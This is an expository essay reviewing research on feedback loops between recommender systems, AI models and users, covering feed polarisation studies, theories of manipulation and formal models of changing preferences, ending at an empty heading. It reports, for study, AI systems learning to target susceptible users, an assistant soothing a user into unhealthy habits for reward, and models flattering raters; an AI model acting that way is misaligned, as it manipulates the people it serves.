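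Both simulations also leave much out. The 2025 paper lists price sensitivity, brand loyalty and the search for novelty as omissions. It cites a field experiment in which Lee and Hosanagar found the paradox at an online retailer. Contrary to the Last.fm comparison, field studies of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues and by Holtz and colleagues found that recommendations reduced the diversity of individual listening.

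### AI models that drift apart with their users

Different risks arise when competing systems each learn from their own users. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe a reinforcing loop in which people with different politics choose different AI models, each model moves towards its users' views as it learns from them, and the growing difference between the models influences which model people choose.

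The evidence for the first step is an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one, even though participants in the later task earned money for accurate answers. In 71% of cases, participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

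To test the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical open models on artificial feedback based on Pew Research Center surveys. In each pair, one copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B.

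Some of these differences may be random, because the study did not train any pairs on the same feedback for comparison. But in all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral pairs disagreed on only 3 to 4% of questions.

The third part of the study simulated the whole loop with 5,000 users and four models that began with slightly different political positions. In each round, users chose a model partly by political fit, and each model then moved towards the average feedback from its users. Another force pulled all four models back towards a shared starting point. Under some settings, the models moved steadily away from one another, and so did their audiences. The models' final positions correlated almost perfectly with their initial ones (0.974), so a slight initial lean could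 determine which side a model ended up on. Under other settings, the pull towards the shared starting point was strong enough to prevent this divergence. Some plausible values based on the experiments led to divergence, and others did not.

Pooling feedback also reduced the separation. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, the two copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 16.9% when half the feedback came from the general population, and 3.8% when all of it did. Each condition was run only once. Pooling doesn't settle whose preferences should define the common target, which Törnberg and colleagues regard as a question for democratic debate.

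A single model could also divide its users by tailoring its answers to them. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback that identified each user's party, Mistral changed its answer according to party on about 19 to 24% of questions, and Qwen on 3 to 4%. This division would be harder to notice because everyone would be using the same product.

The 90–10 audiences are much more divided than the choice experiment suggests. If two models were equally popular and the parties equal in size, a 20-point gap would split each model's audience about 60 to 40. Törnberg and colleagues describe their version as a stress test. They haven't tested whether users would notice the differences that training produced and choose models accordingly, so the complete loop has only been simulated.

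### What happened on Twitter and X

Feeds have existed long enough for researchers to test them on real users. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order. The table shows how much the engagement ranking differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

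| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The ranking therefore selected angrier political tweets that people said they wanted less. Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own side but left hostility towards the other side about the same. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The audit recorded reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in attitude.

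*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) seems to contradict this result, but it measured something different. In its two-week test, the algorithmic timeline contained fewer news links than the chronological one (0.94% of tweets compared with 3.26%), and the links were less extreme and less in line with the user's own politics. The study classified the news sources that tweets linked to, whereas Milli and colleagues asked about the tweets themselves. An algorithm could show fewer links to partisan news sites and more angry posts at the same time.

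Other studies examined which political side benefits. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used Twitter's own long-running experiment, whose control group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts with chronological feeds. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reported that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party before the election. Higher engagement with the party's posts may partly explain this.

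The best evidence on opinions comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Those who switched were, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Neither switch measurably changed party loyalty or affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

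### Rabbit holes on YouTube and TikTok

A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations that become more similar, and sometimes more extreme, because of how the user responds to them. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* reviews some of the evidence that YouTube creates them. Ribeiro and colleagues studied more than 330,000 videos and found that people who commented on milder fringe channels often went on to comment on more extreme ones. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that the algorithm directed right-wing users to extreme content.

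Other studies attribute much of this viewing to the users. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared bots that copied real people's viewing with bots that followed only the recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average, especially where the original viewer had watched a lot of it.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested how recommendations affect opinions in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), an earlier version with three of the experiments, describes a site that resembled YouTube and used YouTube's real recommendations. Participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. One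 algorithm mostly offered videos from the same side as the last one watched, and the other offered an equal mix of both sides. The algorithm changed what people watched but had little effect on their attitudes.

How far a TikTok feed shifts toward a user's interest depends on the topic. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts for up to 16 days. In one set of 32, each account first watched videos on a single polarising topic, then also watched any cooking videos that appeared in its feed. The accounts that started with US politics received 5,117 political videos in total, and politics soon made up about 60 to 80% of their feeds. The totals were 735 for flat-earth theories, 126 for vaccination and 6 for climate change, and cooking gradually took over these feeds.

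Political accounts mostly received videos from the side they had started with, without drifting further towards it. Four accounts that watched both sides received more left-leaning videos, whereas several earlier audits had found that TikTok favoured the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events at the time may explain part of the result.

### Why the findings conflict

The evidence for effects at scale varies considerably:

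| Effect | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking selects angrier and more partisan posts | Shown on Twitter, although news links were less extreme |
| Turning on a feed's algorithm changes political views | Shown on X in 2023, but not for affective polarisation |
| Early popularity grows through ranking | Shown in an experiment with real listeners |
| Individual and collective diversity diverge | Shown at one retailer, disputed for music |
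| Recommendations create political rabbit holes | Disputed |
| Producers' adaptation changes the supply of posts | Plausible, but of unknown size |
| Friends and feeds jointly sustain an interest | Shown only in models |
| AI models and their audiences drive each other apart | Complete loop shown only in a model |

Length of exposure explains some of the disagreement. Participants in the YouTube experiments watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say their results don't rule out effects from longer exposure or effects on especially susceptible people.

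Users' own demand is another source of conflict. People who watch extreme videos often subscribe to the channels or arrive through links on other sites, so their viewing histories mix videos they sought out with videos YouTube offered them. Automated accounts avoid this problem, but they show only what the system recommends and not how people respond.

Platforms also change between studies. YouTube altered its recommendations in 2019, so later audits cannot establish what the older system did. Facebook reduced the visibility of political news in 2021. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that changes to the feed shifted the proportion of political posts that users saw, while the number of such posts barely changed. Two studies of the same update could therefore reach different conclusions if one reported the proportion and the other reported the number.

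The choice of baseline may matter most. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and found no effect on their political attitudes. But those users had already spent time with the algorithm, which may have influenced whom they followed. Gauthier and colleagues observed this influence on X. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and switching it off did not undo those choices. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

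This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. They had chosen it, so they may have differed from other users in ways that also affected how they responded to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

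## When is influence through a loop wrong?

Influence alone cannot make a loop wrong. The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds, and both influenced their users. Even a chronological feed affects what people read and whom they follow, because it gives more space to accounts that post often. Schools, friends and streets full of bakeries change people too.

Feedback cannot be what makes influence wrong either. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe how behaviour and preference cause each other, with or without AI. Someone who lives near a park may start running, get better at it, come to like it and so run more. An account of wrongful influence has to classify some loops as wrong but not this one.

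### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Such practices can cost people money, but the paper treats the challenge to autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own choices, as the deeper harm.

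Suppose a companion app learns that a user replies most readily after midnight, when they are lonely, and begins sending affectionate messages then. The user thinks the timing is a coincidence. Because the app hides the reason, they can't take it into account, for example by muting the app at night. If they knew the reason and still chose to reply, the decision would be their own.

But some influence seems manipulative even in the open. A companion that begs its user not to log off, for example, hides very little. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) agree with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar that an influence can still be manipulation when the person is aware of it and knows how it works. A defender of the hiddenness condition can reply that open pleading is wrong for another reason,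 such as unfair pressure, and that the user can at least recognise the pressure and resist it. But awareness sometimes helps less than that reply assumes, as when Eugene Torres suspected his chatbot of flattery and continued to spiral.

Loops also raise a problem about intention. "Targeting" and "exploiting" normally describe deliberate acts, but the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to single out susceptible users without anyone planning it. If manipulation requires an intention to hide something, a feed that adapts to a person's weakness by accident does not manipulate them. One could answer that the intention may come later, when a company discovers the effect and keeps quiet about it, but this does not cover companies that never look for the effect.

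### Nudges that refit themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria nudges its customers towards fruit by putting it in front of the chocolate cake.

Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump treats all vehicles alike, so it slows ambulances too. The app suggests a route and, if the driver leaves it, calculates another from the car's new position and the current traffic. Yeung uses "hypernudge" for a nudge that is continually adjusted to its target like this. The adjustments draw on both the person's own behaviour and patterns across the population. The data also go back to the designer, who can reuse them elsewhere.

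A customer who dislikes a fixed nudge, such as fruit placed in front of other food, can learn to reach past it. A hypernudge adapts to the user, so the system can use each refusal to adjust its next attempt. The scale also differs, since a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time and a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

Yeung argues that users who consent to the processing of their data have not thereby consented to deception, even if companies say that they agreed to all this. If Facebook tilted its feeds towards the candidates it favoured, a notice that the algorithm serves the company's commercial success would not authorise this. A more specific notice that the feed favours certain candidates might, but only for people who read and understood it. Yeung cites an estimate that reading all the privacy policies a person encounters would take 244 hours a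 year. People also find it hard to judge a cumulative harm one transaction at a time. This difficulty arises in feedback loops because a user who accepts the terms on the first day cannot know what the system will have learned about them by the hundredth day.

Google Maps, however, is a hypernudge that most drivers are glad to have. They choose the destination and can see whether they are getting there. Continual refitting makes influence more effective, but as with the insulin system, whether that influence is wrong depends on who set the target and what the target is. Yeung worries about systems that commercial owners direct toward their own ends. The evidence from feeds on how powerful these systems are is mixed.

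Yeung also finds the liberal view of autonomy inadequate for such cases. If a company discloses that its feed is designed to keep people scrolling, and they agree to use it, liberal theory offers few further grounds for objecting. Yeung draws on research that treats the self as partly a product of its surroundings, including technology. On this account, consent is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the feed may have helped shape the person who consents.

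### What people want and what they cannot resist

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) starts from a simple model of choice. A person has available actions, beliefs about what each would lead to, and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much they value it. A software agent whose reward depends on the person's choice can intervene at different points in this model.

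| Type of influence | What the system works on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The available actions | An advert that the user cannot skip |
| Deception | Beliefs about an option | A headline that misdescribes the article |
| Trading | Options that benefit both sides | A relevant video in return for a click |
| Nudging | Mental shortcuts and biases | A display of which friends shared an item |
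| Second-order effects | Lasting beliefs and utilities | Repeated rewards that create a craving |

A click may reflect temptation, as with Shirali's listener and the favourite singer, so trading, which is how most companies would describe their recommendations, may be less harmless than it looks. Burr and colleagues illustrate this with a 2012 experiment on news sites. Researchers trained a model to tell the most-clicked articles from less popular ones published on the same day, using only titles and short descriptions. They then ranked 33 news outlets by their predicted appeal to BBC readers. The Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun all ranked above the BBC, even though it was the site these readers had gone to.

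Burr and colleagues suggest that people may not look for tabloid stories but cannot resist them when they appear. They ask whether software should follow a user's stated goals instead of the weaknesses that behaviour reveals. Stated goals can also be unreliable, because people may describe the reader they would like to be. The experiment's result could also be explained by tabloids writing better headlines. Regret is somewhat better evidence, since it concerns what a person did. The paper cites 2017 data in which 64% of users regretted their use of Facebook. But Burr and colleagues accept that some users may have no settled "real" goal for a system to discover.

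Influence through a loop is also harder to judge when it changes what a person values, because a trade that was bad by their original values can be good by their new ones.

### Endorsement, and how a loop can manufacture it

People have attitudes to their own preferences. A person may enjoy gambling videos and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. Ashton and Franklin call these attitudes meta-preferences, and Franklin and colleagues connect them with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on endorsing one's own desires. This suggests a test: a change in someone's preferences is acceptable if they endorse it on reflection.

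The test handles welcome influence well. Either Ashton or Franklin dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on dishes that contain them. A rule against all induced shifts would forbid a recipe feed from gradually bringing this about. Ashton and Franklin therefore argue that causal analysis cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowledge of the user's meta-preferences.

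But "on reflection" needs a definition. Many philosophers and economists use the preferences a person would have with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues object that choosing these conditions itself reflects meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and they may not accept what they would prefer when calmer.

A more serious problem is that the loop itself may produce the user's endorsement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries produces more of that than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and approving of it, so nothing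 has gone wrong if only her final opinion counts.

One response is to ask how the change came about. People have views about which processes may change what they like, which Ashton and Franklin call preference-change preferences. Most people are happy to acquire a taste through learning or practice but object to acquiring the same taste through manipulation. Alice might accept new medical evidence easing her worries, but not a program easing them because it was rewarded more for reassuring her. The objection stands even if she likes the result.

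Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent before the change, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. A feed might tell someone that people who watch a certain series tend to become more interested in extreme dieting, and ask whether to continue. It might also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right. Both proposals need good predictions or explanations. Like the endorsement test, they can also fail because a recommender could change users' meta-preferences first and then obtain consent. Ashton and Franklin admit this and say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but how easily a system could shift them is unknown. Asking at the outset avoids the problem, but an early statement may not anticipate good reasons for people to change their minds.

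### Judging the result

Welfare standards avoid some of these problems by judging influence by how well off it leaves people. The closest Franklin and colleagues' article comes to such a standard is Thaler's slogan "nudge, not sludge". Sludge either discourages people from doing what is in their interest or encourages self-defeating behaviour, often by making the better option slow or complicated. A six-step cancellation page is sludge even if it hides nothing and changes nobody's preferences.

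A welfare standard can also detect harm that users have come to accept. If a companion app leaves someone isolated but content, measures of sleep, health or time spent with friends may still show a decline. The usual objection is paternalism, since somebody has to decide that time with friends is better for this person than time with the app. Letting users choose the measures beforehand can reduce this problem, as in the earlier example of a companion with an agreed goal. But if welfare means getting what one wants, the standard has all the difficulties that arise when wants change.

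Average welfare can also rise while some users are made much worse off. Suppose a chatbot makes 98 users better off by 1 point each and two users worse off by 20 points each. The average change is (98 − 40)/100, or 0.58 points, so the chatbot passes a test of average welfare. It would fail a test of fairness, which considers how gains and losses fall on different people, if the two who lose were the least able to protect themselves. Fairness is not sufficient either, because a loop that made every user equally dependent would harm them all equally, and each would still have a complaint.

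### A person whose reward function changes

Carroll and colleagues made the problem of changing wants precise. They began with the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has a single fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their evaluations
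- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person in cognitive state θ would assign to that step

The transition rule T lets the system change the person as well as the world. Because each reward function covers every possible step, any version of the person can judge any moment, including moments when they are in a different state. For example, a sober person can have a view about what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk.

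In the main example, an AI system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer in the next round, and doing nothing returns him to his natural, unconvinced state. Unconvinced Bob assigns 10 to inaction and −100 to conspiracy theories, whereas convinced Bob assigns −100 to inaction and 100 to conspiracy theories. If Bob starts out unconvinced, ten rounds give these totals:

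| Who judges the ten rounds | System always does nothing | System always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Unconvinced Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| Convinced Bob | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is in each round | 100 | 800 |

No policy is best according to both Bobs, and Carroll and colleagues call such a process normatively ambiguous. The third row is close to what a recommender maximises when it adds up clicks as they arrive. Unconvinced Bob objects once, which counts as −100, and then convinced Bob approves nine times.

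Carroll and colleagues argue that adding the scores assumes that one point means the same to both Bobs. Without that assumption, a defender of the third row can't use the fact that 800 is more than 100 to argue that converting Bob is better for him. Unconvinced Bob could block the conversion by scoring the first exposure below −800, but convinced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and the model has no rule for where this should stop.

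The rewards and transitions alone also don't determine which Bob to listen to. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes when tired and appreciates once she has energy. Her rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's. Many people would side with the unconvinced Bob, who objects to the system's influence, and with the energetic Diana, who welcomes it, so no rule that uses only the mathematical structure can match both judgements. A fuller description might include what Bob and Diana think about being changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot express such preferences directly, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another.

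### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in which self counts. The table applies them to Bob, who starts unconvinced, and to Derek, whose case they adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but he would hate being a poet.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
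|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage him until the last round, then stop |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the system | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, provided the system does not alter how he changes | Do nothing | Do nothing |
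| Myopic reward | The present self, one step at a time | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Final reward has some appeal, because people often understand an experience better afterwards, but it lets the system change the person who judges it. Even with a single round, converting Bob scores 100, since he is already convinced when he evaluates it, and leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, in which people judge an answer after it may already have flattered or misled them. The odd policy for Derek has a similar explanation. Stopping in the last round makes him ambitious again, and he then approves of years that he hated at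 the time.

A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial self can still have reason to influence that person, as Derek's case shows. His original ambition favours making him a poet, and the assistant would keep him one however unhappy he became. The same objective can also lead a system to prevent change. If Bob is already convinced when the system starts, his initial reward function favours keeping him convinced, so the system would draw him back in if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

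Natural shifts reward allows for changes the person would have gone through anyway, but gives no credit to a tutor or therapist for improving on them. Constrained real-time reward rules out such help, because the system may not alter the course of the person's cognitive states. Myopic reward fails in another example, where clickbait gets a better response now but later makes the reader disillusioned with the service. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait for a reader who is not yet disillusioned.

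Choosing one privileged self works if the choice is right. The choice seems easy in Bob's case, but a social media feed would need one for every hobby, diet and political party it might influence someone towards.

### Why the cautious criterion favours inaction

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, permits influence but only with unanimous support. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if, for every θ in Θ,

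EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)

where EU_θ is the total reward that the person in state θ would expect from a policy, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Every self the person could become must therefore consider the system at least as good as its absence. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories in k of the ten rounds. Unconvinced Bob scores this at 100 − 110k and inaction at 100, so even k = 1 fails the test, and the only policy left is to do nothing. Convinced Bob would score inaction at −1,000, but inaction still passes because the test compares every policy with inaction, and inaction always equals itself.

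The more a system can change someone, the more selves have a veto, and the more likely it is that one of them will use it. The criterion is therefore strictest for the systems with the most influence. This may be an advantage, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should reconsider whether to build the system. But inaction can also do harm, as when tired Diana vetoes the trainer's nudges and stays on the couch.

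Unanimity also offers less protection than it appears to. In another example, a man named Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and thinks he should drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target. An assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers this to inaction, and ParetoUD selects it. But Charlie's own evaluation of his situation falls from −1 a day to −5, because he is now worried and still short of his new target. The criterion is based on which of two courses of events each self prefers, so it leaves out how the person feels while living through them. Carroll and colleagues mark this policy as hard to assess.

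### Compared with what?

The cautious criterion compares each policy with a baseline of inaction. Any claim that a loop changed someone also needs a baseline, and each of the three main candidates has its own difficulties.

The first is what would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues use this to define influence: a policy influences a person if the person's reward functions would have developed differently under inaction. It is often unclear what inaction would be. In the clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on votes would do so by default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a search engine, a friend or nobody. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid people to stop using AI assistants, some participants asked other people for help, so removing the system brought in other influences.

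A neutral feed is easier to specify. In an earlier paper, Carroll and others treated the changes a person would undergo with random recommendations as natural, and penalised a recommender for departing from them. Ashton and Franklin approve of penalising the wrong kind of shift but criticise this way of identifying it, because some users welcome changes that a random feed would never produce. A random feed is also not neutral in content, because it reflects the catalogue it draws from. If most of the videos are angry, most of the recommendations will be too, and if producers have adapted to the ranking, the loop has already shaped the catalogue.

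The user's earlier self is a natural baseline for people who feel that an app has changed them. But by this baseline, all change counts as deviation, including growing up and learning a language. Using it also requires choosing a date, because someone who joins a new service after years on another has one earlier self from the day they joined and a different one from before they used any feed.

Bob's case shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose he already believes conspiracy theories when a new feed takes over, and one in five videos in the catalogue promotes them. The new feed can keep showing him those videos or stop.

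| Baseline | Bob under the baseline | If the feed keeps showing them | If the feed stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self, on the day the feed took over | Stays convinced | No induced shift | Induced shift |
| No system | Unconvinced from the second round | Induced shift | No induced shift |
| Random feed | Convinced about a fifth of the time | Shift towards conviction | Shift away from it |

Bob's life is the same in every column, but the verdict differs. If the baseline is his earlier self, the feed that keeps him convinced counts as having no effect on him, while the one that lets him recover counts as having changed him.

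The cautious criterion is just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. Suppose the baseline is the existing feed, which shows conspiracy theories in all ten rounds, rather than the absence of the system. Convinced Bob scores that feed at 1,000 and any feed with fewer conspiracy theories lower, so he vetoes every change. The criterion now rules out showing Bob fewer conspiracy theories, although it previously ruled out showing him any. A company that could choose its current feed as the baseline would satisfy the criterion by leaving the feed as it is.

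## How can a norm be built into the loop?

A designer who has settled on a standard and a baseline still has to decide where in the loop to apply them. A rule can limit what the system senses, what it optimises, how strongly it responds, the trajectory that results, or the pattern across all users. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to find the points that need protection. It diagrams the causal links between a system's decision, its surroundings and its objective to show what the system has an incentive to observe and to control. A companion app scored on the number of messages it receives, for example, may have an incentive to observe when its user is lonely and to control how lonely they become.

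### Limits on sensing

The simplest rule withholds a signal from the system, which amounts to setting the gain on that signal to zero. If a companion app has no record of when its user replies, it cannot learn that affectionate messages work best after midnight. This rule requires no theory of the user, and an auditor can check it by inspecting the data the system receives.

The rule fails when other data carry the same information. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained could identify susceptible users by their favourite colour, and an app without a clock might infer that it is late when a user writes that they can't sleep.

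A milder rule keeps the signals but gives explicit wishes more weight than reflexes. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that reflexes are ambiguous, since people may click an item because it is convenient or skip one because the timing is bad. Shirali's listener, for example, wants calm music while working but listens longer to a favourite singer. Suppose listening time gives the singer a score of 1 and calm music 0.5, while the listener's stated wish gives calm music 1 and the singer 0. If the stated wish has weight w and listening time has weight 1 − w, calm music scores 0.5 + 0.5w and the singer scores 1 − w. Calm music therefore ranks first when w is above one third.

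*Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) describes a recommender that combines a user's commands with a memory of their preferences, and can remove items that violate a strict requirement. Such a filter applies regardless of the user's past behavior. If a listener rules out songs with vocals, the recommender removes them even if the listener has often played them before.

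According to Franklin and colleagues, many companies stopped using stated preferences, such as ratings, because they predicted behaviour less well. But people sometimes act on impulses they would rather resist, so stated preferences can be a better guide to what people want even when they predict behaviour poorly.

Limits on what a system can sense also don't constrain what it outputs, so it can influence people without having observed any of their habits. The recommender in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) scores items only against preferences that people state and rank, such as a pool first, then Wi-Fi, then a restaurant. A language model then writes explanations designed to nudge people towards sustainable options.

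### Penalties on induced shift

A rule can instead act on the objective, by subtracting points for harm. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show that this can have no effect at all. In their model the recommender never suggests harmful items. A user either clicks a recommendation or finds something elsewhere, where harmful items exist. The system maximises

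P(click) − λ · P(harm)

where λ is the weight on harm, and P(harm) is the chance that the user looks elsewhere multiplied by the harmful share of what they would choose there. If tastes are fixed, so is that share, and the only way to reduce harm is to win more clicks. The feed that maximises clicks is therefore optimal for every value of λ.

A feed that wins more clicks can still lead to more harm if it alters users' tastes. Suppose users click on feed A 80% of the time and feed B 70%, and 10% of the choices they make elsewhere are harmful. Feed A then leads to harm in 2% of rounds and feed B in 3%. But if feed A gradually raises the harmful share of choices elsewhere to 30%, it leads to harm in 6% of rounds. In an experiment based on film ratings, where parental guidelines determined which films counted as harmful, methods that accounted for changing tastes performed up to 77% better than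 the alternatives.

The penalty therefore has to take account of changes in the user, which a platform cannot observe directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating them from ordinary logs before deployment:

1. Collect records of the lists that users saw and the items they chose.
2. Train a model to predict each user's next choice by first estimating their current preferences, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
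3. Simulate a new recommender by having the model choose from its list, adding that choice to the history and repeating.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with others that the designer considers safe.

They use two safe comparisons, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop with random recommendations. The penalised system maximises

E(current) + ν₁ · E(initial) + ν₂ · E(random)

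Each E is the value of the items the user chooses under a different set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The system's reward is therefore highest for items that the user likes now and would also have liked without its influence.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who tended to adopt preferences that were easy to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave a recommender an incentive to move users towards those tastes. The table shows the results when the recommenders trained directly on these users and all three terms had equal weight.

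| Recommender | E(current) | E(initial) | E(random) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove users' tastes into a narrow region, where they chose items they would initially have considered worthless. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight, though few companies would accept it voluntarily.

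A real platform could not train on its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained recommenders on the learned model. The penalised long-term version did almost as well, with a true sum of 15.52. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating bad recommenders. Its estimate for the unpenalised one in the table was 8.91, when the true sum was 6.33. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a regulator who set a fixed pass mark might approve some that should fail.

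Another difficulty is that logs from people who have used personalised feeds for years don't show what they preferred before the feeds could influence them. Carroll and colleagues outline a second model that infers a user's initial preferences from later behaviour and simulates how those preferences would have developed with a different feed. It relies on the same assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.

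A penalty won't deter a system when the gain is large enough to outweigh it. In the earlier two-day example, drawing a user into political disputes gained 8.5 clicks over 30 days. Over 60 days it would gain 17.5. A one-off penalty of 10 clicks would therefore deter a system that plans over 30 days but not one that plans over 60. Subtracting 0.3 clicks for every day the shift lasts would deter the system at any horizon, but only because the shift adds exactly 0.3 clicks per day in this example.

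Some shifts in preference also should not be penalised. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tests shopping assistants with users who start without opinions on some features of a product. Within five turns of conversation, the assistant has to help them form enough opinions to recognise the item that suits them. A system that left preferences unchanged would do badly on this test. Ashton and Franklin add that blocking a change someone wants can trap them in a preference they would like to lose.

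### Removing the incentive

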